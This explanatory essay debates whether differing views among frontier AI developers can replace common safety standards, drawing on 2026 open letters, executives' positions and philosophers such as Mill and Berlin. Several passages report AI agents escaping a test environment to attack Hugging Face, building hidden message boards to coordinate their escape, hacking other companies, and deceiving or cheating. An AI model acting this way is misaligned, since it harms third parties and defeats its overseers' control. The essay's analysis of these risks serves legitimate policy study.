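# Is a range of views among AI developers valuable, and can it be a basis for policy?

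## What the claim says, and how it became a live dispute in 2026

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The leaders of these frontier developers disagree in public about how dangerous AI is, how fast it should advance and what governments should do about it. Their employees also disagree, as do the politicians, campaigners and writers who comment on their work. The spectrum of opinion is the range of these views at any one time.

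Some people think policy should protect the range of views among AI developers. They argue that nobody has found the right approach yet, so it would be rash to push every developer towards the same one. Others answer that a range of opinions doesn't prevent accidents, and that every frontier developer should have to meet common safety standards, meaning the same requirements on testing, reporting, security or pace, whatever its executives believe. In the second half of 2026 the disagreement became a public quarrel among chief executives, with open letters, a leaked bill and tens of millions of dollars in election spending.

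### The claim and the counterclaim

The case for variety runs in three steps:

1. Nobody yet knows the right way to build and govern advanced AI.
2. If everyone adopted one answer and it turned out to be wrong, the mistake would be hard to correct.
3. So policy should keep several views alive among those with the power to act.

Step 1 sounds like fallibilism, the view that any belief people now hold, however good their evidence, may be wrong. But fallibilism alone doesn't justify variety in AI. A fallibilist will grant that today's engineering codes may contain errors and still want every bridge to meet them. An advocate of variety also has to argue that the evidence available today leaves the main questions open. That is probably true of some questions, such as how much automated research will speed up AI progress. It is much less plausible of others, such as whether a developer should protect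 its models from thieves.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Rivals' results may expose one company's wrong view, but if every company holds that view, there is nothing to compare it with, and staff, suppliers and regulators have by then arranged their work around it. How hard the error is to correct still depends on the view. Congress can repeal a reporting rule that proves useless, but if developers hand AI research over to systems that nobody can control, they may never get a chance to reconsider. This example also counts against the claim, because a single developer could make that mistake without anyone else agreeing to it.

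There is also a gap before step 3, because the first two steps concern what people believe and the third concerns people with power. Universities and newspapers could preserve every dissenting view even if all the developers followed one rulebook. An advocate of variety therefore needs the further premise that a view gets a proper test only when somebody can act on it. This is plausible, since people learn a lot about frontier models by building them. But it also creates a problem, because whoever acts on a mistaken view may harm people who never shared it.

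The counterclaim has premises of its own:

1. Some harms from advanced AI would fall on everyone, whichever developer caused them.
2. Preventing those harms takes care from every frontier developer, so the least careful one sets the level of protection.
3. Competition punishes any company or country that takes costly care alone.
4. So a range of views cannot do the work of common safety standards.

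*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from premise 3. In this statement, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

The counterclaim is compatible with the right answer being unknown, since a person can be unsure about AI and want common standards for that reason. The two positions conflict only where a standard presupposes an answer. A duty to report accidents commits a developer to almost no opinion about AI, but a "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves also binds developers who think going faster than the limit is safe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested such a limit as a subject for international agreement, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement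 on safety* (2026) places it among the hardest of his proposals to achieve. Most proposals lie somewhere between these two, and asking how much agreement each one forces is more useful than asking whether its author is for or against regulation.

### Five things that "diversity" can mean

In this debate, "diversity" can mean at least five different things, and an argument for one of them may fail to support another or even count against it.

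People disagree about what AI will do. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects talk of AI doom and regards safety as an engineering problem rather than a legal one, according to *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026), an article in the Shanghai news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻). Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in a comment he added to *Pacing the Frontier*. These accounts of the same facts cannot both be right, and evidence could in principle decide between them.

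Differences over research methods are of another kind, because two methods can both be sound. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, cites CyberGym and ExploitGym, tests of whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software. Chris Olah leads research at Anthropic on interpretability, the attempt to read what goes on inside a model. A behavioural test can miss what a model would do in untested circumstances, and a reading of its internals can be incomplete, which is a good reason to fund both. Song and Olah both signed the July statement, making the same request of the government despite their different methods.

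Developers also differ in their safety practices before and after releasing a model, although a single developer could adopt all three of the following. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, would rather give competitors a week or two to review each new model. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, says that his company held back its Muse model for months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to go first.

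A disagreement about values can persist no matter how much evidence there is. In his August 2026 manifesto, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that there is "no single objective answer" to how people define the best life. The activists whom Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, calls AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Even if somebody proved that a model could never cause an accident, the populists would still object to a few rich companies owning it, and they would not be mistaken about the facts.

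Finally, "diversity" can refer to the number of parties with power to decide. A company can keep a model closed, so that outsiders can use it only through the company's own service. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter defending open-weight models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes their argument that a few closed models amount to "a small number of single points of failure". Publishing a model's weights lets more people decide what to do with it. Some of them may have new ideas about safety, but that isn't guaranteed.

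An argument for one of these may not support another. Uncertainty about which methods work is a reason to fund several research programmes, but not to let developers choose whether to report accidents. Ten laboratories could pursue ten research programmes under one reporting rule, and the rule would help them because each would learn from the others' failures.

If people value different things in life, an AI model should probably be able to serve different ends, but that does not show that the world benefits from a variety of opinions on whether a model should help a stranger make a biological weapon.

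The argument from single points of failure supports having more parties, but those parties could turn out to be copies of one another. The signatories of the open-weights letter also defended distillation, the common and often sensible practice of training one model on the outputs of another. If a hundred companies all distilled the same parent model, they could inherit the same flaws, leaving a hundred parties with power but not much diversity of any other kind. More parties also means more parties that have to be careful, which is awkward for anyone who accepts the second premise of the counterclaim.

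### From July to November 2026

The open letters came first, starting with the open-weights letter dated 24 July. Microsoft shepherded it, and Willison reads it as an attempt to prevent US limits on open-weight models. Nvidia and Amazon signed it, and OpenAI added its name later. Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July it published its own position, in which Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning open weights but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July, after what ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes as an extensive security incident at OpenAI. One copy of the statement lists 1,171 signatories, while on 2 August Willison put the number at 1,324.

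Within a single week, one group of companies warned against concentrating AI in a few hands, and employees of several frontier developers asked for a way to slow the whole field down. A government could meet both requests by protecting open-weight models and building tools to pace AI development, although each newly published model would make the second task harder.

On 10 August, Zuckerberg set out his case for distributing AI widely (Mion, 2026, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). The dispute intensified sharply in September. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, and OpenAI published a long post in favour of mandatory national safety requirements. On 12 September, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) covered a new essay by Amodei, *We Must Pace the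 Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei had long hoped that companies would compete to be safe, but he now concluded that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that development had to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

Zuckerberg replied on 15 September in a post that ABC News covered in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He argued that each company was responsible for making its own technology safe, and that the threat of legal liability already gave companies a reason to do so. He added that laboratories should spend the great majority of their computing power on serving users instead of racing towards self-improving AI. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several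 weeks. By the next morning, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) described a growing rift in the industry.

In October the debate shifted from whether to slow down to who should write the rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), published on 18 October, describes a draft that would let the government block the release of a model it judged to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Two days later, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the company was defending itself against criticism. Because the backlash was against one developer's text, it is weak evidence about how people would receive a common standard written by someone else.

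Before the US elections on 3 November, AI-focused political committees spent $72.3 million, by Gage's count. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The committee network that venture capitalists and OpenAI's president had funded to resist regulation lost all three of the competitive races it entered. Gage advises caution about results like these, since Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats.

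Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November, in anticipation of Democrats taking control of both chambers of Congress in January. Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. In the essay, Amodei proposed principles for a law and argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. A day later, Terry (2026) described the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic as chilly in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

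### Where executives and commentators stand

Huamani's survey of the industry, from the middle of September, makes it possible to place the other main figures.

Altman wants AI progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be, under a federal framework and an agreement between the United States and China. Musk backs a slowdown and trusts rival developers more than government officials to judge whether a model is fit for release. Demis Hassabis, the chairman and co-founder of Google DeepMind, agrees with the direction of Amodei's plan and has proposed a standards body, probably funded by industry, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Huang thinks market forces are enough and no new laws are necessary. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomes deliberate pacing but objects to a handful of companies controlling it.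 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, shares the goal of safe development but worries that Anthropic adds to the danger by treating its model Claude as if it were a person.

Huang and Zuckerberg disagree with most of the others about whether the industry should slow down together, but the divisions are different over who should check the models. Musk favors competitors, Hassabis a new standards body, and Nadella a much wider group that includes other countries and academia. Zuckerberg agrees with Amodei on this point. His post of 15 September called independent evaluators best practice and asked for a larger and more varied set of them. Musk shared Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right" and a few days later answered Zuckerberg's post with "Cool", so it would be unwise to rely much on what executives write on social media.

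Views also differ within companies, so the number of companies is a poor measure of the number of opinions. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* less than two months before Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. The two positions are compatible, because the signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown, but the two men clearly differ in emphasis. OpenAI says that it supports state safety laws as well as federal ones, but its president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million to a political network that wants one federal law to override state laws.

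Outside the companies there are more positions still. Gage sorts the groups in American AI politics into six:

- The Tech Right expects abundance from AI and thinks that regulation protects incumbents and helps China.
- The AI Safety camp thinks that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules on frontier developers now.
- AI Ethics groups concentrate on bias and discrimination.
- AI Populists want to take power over AI away from the technology industry.
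- MAGA Populists, from Donald Trump's own base, care about child safety and have turned against data centres.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

Other observers count differently. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad Dialogue Across Differences* has three schools, which it calls accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) criticizes an earlier division between people who worry about AI ethics and people who worry about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what humans intend. It treats both camps as stereotypes that hide a more complicated set of differences and similarities. The totals vary because observers use different questions to sort people. Gage says five of her factions differ over what AI is, while the AI Populists differ from the rest because they ask who has power.

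Each camp is also divided. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes conservatives who fear for workers, families and local communities and want limits on chatbots for minors or on data centre construction, which brings them into conflict with the Tech Right. In the safety camp, some want to shut down frontier development, while others see Anthropic as the best hope available.

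Even the meaning of "safety" depends on who is speaking. According to the September edition of Gage's *The AI Factions*, it can mean preventing human extinction, preventing discrimination or protecting children. To the Tech Right it can mean regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. People with such different ideas of the problem have still acted together. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Opponents of the moratorium ranged from Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders on the left to Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon on the right.

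## The case for keeping a range of views among developers

Advocates of a range of views among AI developers give four reasons: the dissenters may be right, trying several approaches is prudent, people's values conflict, and rivals keep one another in check. They often fail to distinguish these reasons, as Zuckerberg does in *The Future is for Everyone*, but the reasons rest on different premises and lead to different policies.

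### The dissenter may be right

The classic defence of dissent is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill did not suppose that dissenters were usually right. In his second chapter he argued that silencing them does harm even when they are probably wrong, on four grounds:

1. The unpopular opinion may be true, and the people who are sure it is false are not infallible.
2. If it is false, it may still contain some truth that the prevailing opinion leaves out.
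3. If the prevailing opinion is the whole truth, people who never have to defend it will hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the reasons for it.
4. Eventually they will forget what it means, and it will stop affecting what they do.

Mill thought the most common case was an opinion that is partly true. His example was Rousseau, whose attacks on civilization contained more error than the opinions of his day but also some truths that those opinions lacked. Someone today could see Huang the same way, or the employees who asked for a way to slow the industry down, depending on which side they think is mostly wrong. Mill's worry about prejudice applies to safety work in particular. If a developer runs a required test but nobody on its staff can explain what danger the test is supposed to catch, the test is the kind of dead rule that Mill described.

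Mill also considered the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars based on opinions that may be wrong, so they should also be able to suppress opinions they judge dangerous. He answered that acting on an opinion that everyone has been free to attack is very different from forbidding the attack. This is a good answer, but it doesn't help anyone who opposes common safety standards. On Mill's reasoning, Congress could order every frontier developer to run the same security tests, as long as developers and their employees remained free to call the tests useless and publish their evidence.

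So an advocate of variety needs to defend acting differently, and the third chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* seems to offer a defence. Mill argues for "different experiments of living" because people can learn the worth of a way of life, like that of an opinion, only if somebody can try it. But he says people must run these experiments at their own risk, and adds that nobody pretends actions should be as free as opinions. In his example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but a man who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house may deserve punishment.

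Frontier developers' experiments put outsiders at risk. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent that should have stayed inside an isolated test environment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had not agreed to take part in the experiment. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, OpenAI's agents had set up secret message boards to coordinate their escape, and rebuilt them after OpenAI found and deleted them.

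In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill observed that governments tend to do things the same way everywhere, whereas individuals and voluntary associations try many ways and so produce more experience. He wanted the state to collect that experience and share it so that each experimenter could learn from the others. He argued for spreading power as widely as efficiency allows, while sending information to a central body with "a right to know all that is done".

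Mill would have let the central body do more than collect reports when local failures affected other areas. He thought England's Poor Law Board, which supervised local relief of the poor, rightly had powers of compulsion, because a badly run district sent its paupers into the districts around it. He also thought that requiring a medical certificate for every purchase of poison went too far, but that the law could make sellers record who was buying it and why.

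Applied to AI, this argument would mean letting developers try different methods, requiring them to report the results, and using compulsion where one company's failure would harm others. It supports variety in practice better than anything in the chapter on free discussion, and it also calls for common standards. But Mill trusted human judgement because people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. That reason for tolerating an experiment doesn't apply when a mistake would leave nobody able to correct it.

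### Several bets instead of one

The portfolio argument, which starts from the same ignorance, is that when nobody knows which approach will work, people should divide their limited money and talent among several at once. The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2017) applied this argument to her own field in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*.

Krakovna sorted research by its assumptions. Some researchers assume that future AI will resemble today's, so they can study present systems, such as agents that learn from rewards and find ways to collect them without doing the task, and expect later agents to do the same more cleverly. Researchers who doubt the resemblance have more reason to derive safety properties from first principles. Researchers also disagree about whether to write down what an AI should value or let it learn from human feedback, and whether to build one unified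 agent or many separately trained parts, some of which could check the others.

Krakovna considers a line of research worthwhile if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She defended the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on the grounds that no other group was working from its combination of assumptions. Her list of neglected options included modular systems and less popular ways of training agents, but not large language models, which now dominate the field. This omission supports her warning about unknown unknowns, but it also suggests that a portfolio drawn up by experts can miss what actually happens.

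The argument works for research for four reasons. Nobody can tell in advance which line of research will succeed. Different lines rest on different assumptions, so they need not all fail together. If one succeeds and its method is published, other developers can copy it. And a failure usually wastes only money and time.

A range of release policies is harder to defend than a range of research approaches, because a failed release can harm outsiders, and one company's care does not undo the harm from another's carelessness. Variety in how developers check a model before release falls between the two in how easy it is to defend. If Anthropic's embedded evaluators and Meta's long delay of Muse both meet a minimum standard, the industry will probably learn more from having both than from having one, because other companies can copy whichever catches more problems.

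A portfolio also needs a manager who looks at the whole collection and buys what is missing. Krakovna was addressing grantmakers, who can do this, and she raised the idea of a lottery among proposals that had already passed a quality filter. Nobody does this for frontier developers. Each picks the methods that suit its own products and deadlines, so five companies can easily make the same bet. Krakovna noted in 2017 that safety researchers in industry tended to assume more similarity between present and future systems than researchers at MIRI did, so the companies already leaned towards one side. Leaving the companies alone won't produce a varied portfolio, so anyone persuaded by the portfolio argument should want public or charitable money to go to the methods that companies neglect.

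### Goods that conflict

Hedging across several views makes sense when a question has a right answer that nobody has found yet, but the twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some moral questions have no single right answer. His value pluralism is the view that there are many goods, which can conflict and cannot all be ranked on one scale. Courage may conflict with compassion, or freedom with equality. Berlin thought these goods were real, so he was not a relativist, but he also thought that even perfect reasoning could not spare people from choosing between them.

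Eli Lehrer, president of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies this to AI in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* (2025). He argues, roughly, that a model that gives moral advice has to weigh goods against each other, and that a law making every model weigh them the same way would impose one ranking on everybody. He concludes that general-purpose models should differ in moral temperament, as people do, and should acquire judgement by dealing with users and trainers who disagree.

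Lehrer's example of a system without judgement is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021 after training it on millions of crowd-sourced moral decisions. Delphi rejected lying to protect a friend, then reversed its answer when asked about "a woman lying to protect a friend". Lehrer blames the method, which averaged people's opinions without a grasp of intention or harm. That may be right, but Delphi may simply have been a weak model, and it isn't obvious that exposing a model to more disagreement would make it more consistent.

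Lehrer also argues that a range of designs would make AI safer. If all AI systems share the same assumptions, one design flaw could spread through billions of them, whereas different designs would help stop the spread. This depends on how much real models differ, which is an empirical question. It also depends on law. Lehrer wants separate training environments, technical systems and oversight bodies for high-stakes duties, so that a superintelligence (an AI more capable than any human) can be contained, and he relies partly on the law to enforce the separation.

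Lehrer opposes a single ethical code that binds every model. He counts the European Union's AI Act among such codes, along with the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights if it became mandatory. But he accepts a good deal of regulation, as long as it governs what AI systems do and not what they appear to think. He thinks existing law on discrimination, privacy and liability should apply to AI, and that new dangers may justify narrow new rules. He also thinks AI systems that perform surgery or design bridges should follow the code of the profession and need some form of licence.

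Value pluralism therefore conflicts with common safety standards much less than Lehrer's title suggests. A duty to protect model weights from theft does not require ranking courage against compassion. A law that slows the whole industry is a harder case, because it may delay cures in order to prevent accidents, and reasonable people will weigh those differently. A pluralist can fairly object to presenting such a law as the only rational choice, but that is not an objection to passing it. As Lehrer grants, the law must sometimes decide between competing moral claims, and in a liberal society the losers remain free to call the decision wrong.

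Value pluralism does not give developers a special role either. A single company could serve many values by letting each user adjust its model, and having ten companies would not guarantee a range of values, because they could all settle on the same ones.

### Rivals as a check on each other

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, contrasts two visions of a safe future. In the first, which he calls Singleton, the most trustworthy people happen to be first to build a single, extremely powerful AI, so everyone's safety depends on the quality of its design. In the second, Plural, almost everyone has access to powerful AIs of many kinds and can use them for protection. Naam prefers Plural. He expects accidents and malicious use, but points out that concentrated power caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. He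 therefore puts the burden of proof on those who think AI is too dangerous to make widely available.

That objection seems fair against anyone who wants a singleton, but most of the people now calling for common standards don't. Amodei and Hassabis, for instance, want rules that bind several competing companies. One reader replied to Naam by asking him to imagine a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The comparison is harsh, but it raises the central question of whether spreading a technology helps defenders as much as attackers.

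The evidence now includes real incidents as well as thought experiments. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. Each was a failure of control, though none involved a runaway AI in Naam's sense.

Zuckerberg's manifesto is the fullest version of the balance-of-power argument. A shorter one had appeared in the Wall Street Journal, which Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) covered on 28 July, the day that *Pacing the Frontier* came out. For Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, he said that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks that other people were discussing. His reasoning goes like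 this:

1. People's values differ, and some of them conflict.
2. A single superintelligence would have to put some values above others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check each other's power.
4. So the safest course is to give everyone a superintelligent agent that pursues its user's goals.

Zuckerberg supports this with two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he thinks, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford better help. One person with a superintelligent cybersecurity expert could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, these experts would find and repair weaknesses everywhere.

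The lawyer example is persuasive, but the fair result depends on a judge who decides between the two equally good lawyers and on rules of procedure that both follow. There is no judge between a hacker and a hospital. Their tasks are also unequal, because the hacker needs one way in and the hospital has to close all of them. Everyone might still be safer in the end, as Zuckerberg expects, once AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, it matters who gets the tools first. He accepts this, since he proposes that frontier developers give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can start patching critical systems early. He also writes that defenders must always have more power and resources than bad actors. That policy is sensible, but it means his security plan relies on unequal access.

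Both examples compare ownership by one party with ownership by everybody. They leave out the option most of his opponents propose, a few owners under common rules.

Spreading capability also does not ensure a range of views among developers. If Meta alone supplied an agent to every person on Earth, billions of people would have superintelligence, all from one developer. Only a small part of Zuckerberg's essay directly addresses differences between developers. He writes that the balance would be better still if several frontier labs had models with different values, which could check each other. This is hard to reconcile with his view that an aligned agent should share the goals of its user and not those of the company that made it. If every lab took that advice, the labs would no longer supply the different values that he wants as a check.

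Some of Zuckerberg's critics want decentralization more than he does. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about open-source AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has argued for distributed AI for decades. According to Shimabukuro (2026), who compiled a round-up of reactions with the help of an AI model, Goertzel objected that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself, and compared Meta's offer to owning a home in a company town.

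Computing power is another difficulty. *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Meta is trying to catch up. Someone who downloads a free model may still have to rent machines from one of these companies to do anything ambitious with it.

### Harms that allow no second attempt

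Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle a harm that "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. Zuckerberg does discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, each at some length, but he answers Newton's objection for only some of them.

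To prevent harm from cyberattacks, Zuckerberg proposes that developers hand over early versions of their models, lend engineers to the government and help the police identify people who misuse AI. He notes that Hugging Face used openly available models to patch its systems after its own security incident. His plan is reasonable for a long series of attacks if the victims survive each one. It is less clear what he would do if the government found a weakness that it could not repair before the planned release. He dislikes fixed review periods and warns that even a month's delay could endanger America's lead, although he accepts that taking more time may sometimes be worthwhile when the lead is larger.

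Zuckerberg's answer on biology is weaker. He observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a serious problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He wants developers to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. Beyond that, he would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. Newton is right here, because if the first such example is a pandemic, adjusting afterwards comes too late for the people it kills. Harm may also have been rare partly because few people had the expertise, and a superintelligent biology tutor for everyone would end that scarcity.

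Zuckerberg himself describes how loss of control could be unrecoverable. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers, and become the single superintelligence he fears. He adds that any lab that refuses to let its AI direct a substantial share of its computing power towards self-improvement will fall behind.

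Part of Zuckerberg's answer is that the market will show whether AI is under control. He reasons that people won't trust agents with their private affairs unless the agents serve them well, so if billions of people use and scrutinize them, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. But such widespread use wouldn't establish this. People often adopt products whose faults come to light years later, and a fault that appears only in rare circumstances could go unnoticed by a great many satisfied users.

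Zuckerberg also wants Meta, the other frontier labs and like-minded cloud companies to build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting a significant majority of it to goals that people set. He considers whether several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time and their systems might check each other, but this would require some of the systems to be benevolent, and he doubts that anyone can count on that.

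By Zuckerberg's own account, a lab that broke the commitment and put more into self-improvement would pull ahead of the labs that kept it. The plan therefore works only if every frontier lab complies, which makes the limit on self-improvement a demanding common safety standard. Yet when Zuckerberg repeated the recommendation in September, he was arguing against a coordinated approach to safety.

Zuckerberg does not want to make these decisions alone. Under the arrangement he announced in August, Meta's independent directors have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He encourages other companies to do something similar and thinks an industry-wide version would be helpful, but does not explain what should happen to a company that refuses to join.

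## The case that differing views cannot replace common safety standards

People who want common safety standards worry mainly about a company that refuses to adopt them. They disagree about AI among themselves, and they accept that developers will keep disagreeing too. But however sound a developer's views are, it can apply them only to its own models, and a careless rival's model can still harm anyone.

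### Why slowing down alone is hard

*Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed in July 2026, argues roughly as follows. The leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but AI systems could improve faster than people learn to understand or control them. Governments, companies and the public may therefore need the option to buy time. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has yet built the technical and governance tools for slowing down together.

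If nobody knows how fast automated research will go, a way to slow it down is worth having even if nobody ever uses it. An opponent could fairly worry that a government able to slow a whole industry might do so for bad reasons, but that worry bears more on who should control this power than on whether it should exist.

The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Amodei. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge requires people to know that the others agree, as well as agreeing themselves. A head of research who privately favours slowing down will probably keep quiet if every rival seems eager to race. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

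The premise about competition is too strong if it means that no company ever slows down alone. Meta held Muse back for months. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes several changes Anthropic made in the autumn. The company delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next generation of models from November to January. It stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. More than 100 employees were moving to alignment, security and safeguards work, joining dozens who had already moved. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier to help with research on its successors.

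But a company acting alone has little time to spare for safety. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead can spend half of it on safety, but not a year. Its rivals also don't have to wait. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model, according to Constantin.

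Anthropic has also argued that a full pause by one laboratory would achieve little, because it would change "who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, repeated these words in a commentary on Amodei's September essay. The argument may be true, but it is also convenient for a company in the lead to believe. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering, which went ahead in November.

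### From disclosure to binding rules

Amodei used to ask for much less, and his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives two reasons for his earlier caution. Regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and people struggle to foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. He thought a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, so that regulators could learn which risks were real before writing stricter rules.

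By June he thought the risks were clear enough to target. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favoritism. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats airplanes.

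Advocates of variety say it is too early to settle on an answer. Amodei agreed in 2023, but later evidence changed his mind, above all the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who reads that evidence differently can still disagree with him, but they have to argue about what the models can do and can no longer rely on general uncertainty about AI.

In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing capabilities down as well: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

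1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
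3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require other AI developers to do the same. Amodei does not think the steps must be taken strictly in order.

He also had to explain what researchers would do with the extra time. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he saw little sense in it, because the models of the day were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them how alignment goes wrong. He believes that an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. If researchers learn little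 in that time, the delay will have postponed AI's benefits without making it much safer.

The November essay turned the plan into five principles for a federal law, which Stanton set out in detail:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or deploying one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, and also internal training or deployment, through a well-defined administrative process.
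3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement. A waiting period before a much stronger model can help to build its successors is one possible form.
5. The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The June proposal mainly covered whether a model could be sold, whereas the November principles also cover what a company does with a model on its own computers. This wider scope seems right if the danger comes from automated research or from agents that escape during a test, since either can cause harm before the model goes on sale. But it also intrudes much further into a private business and makes the choice of inspector much more important.

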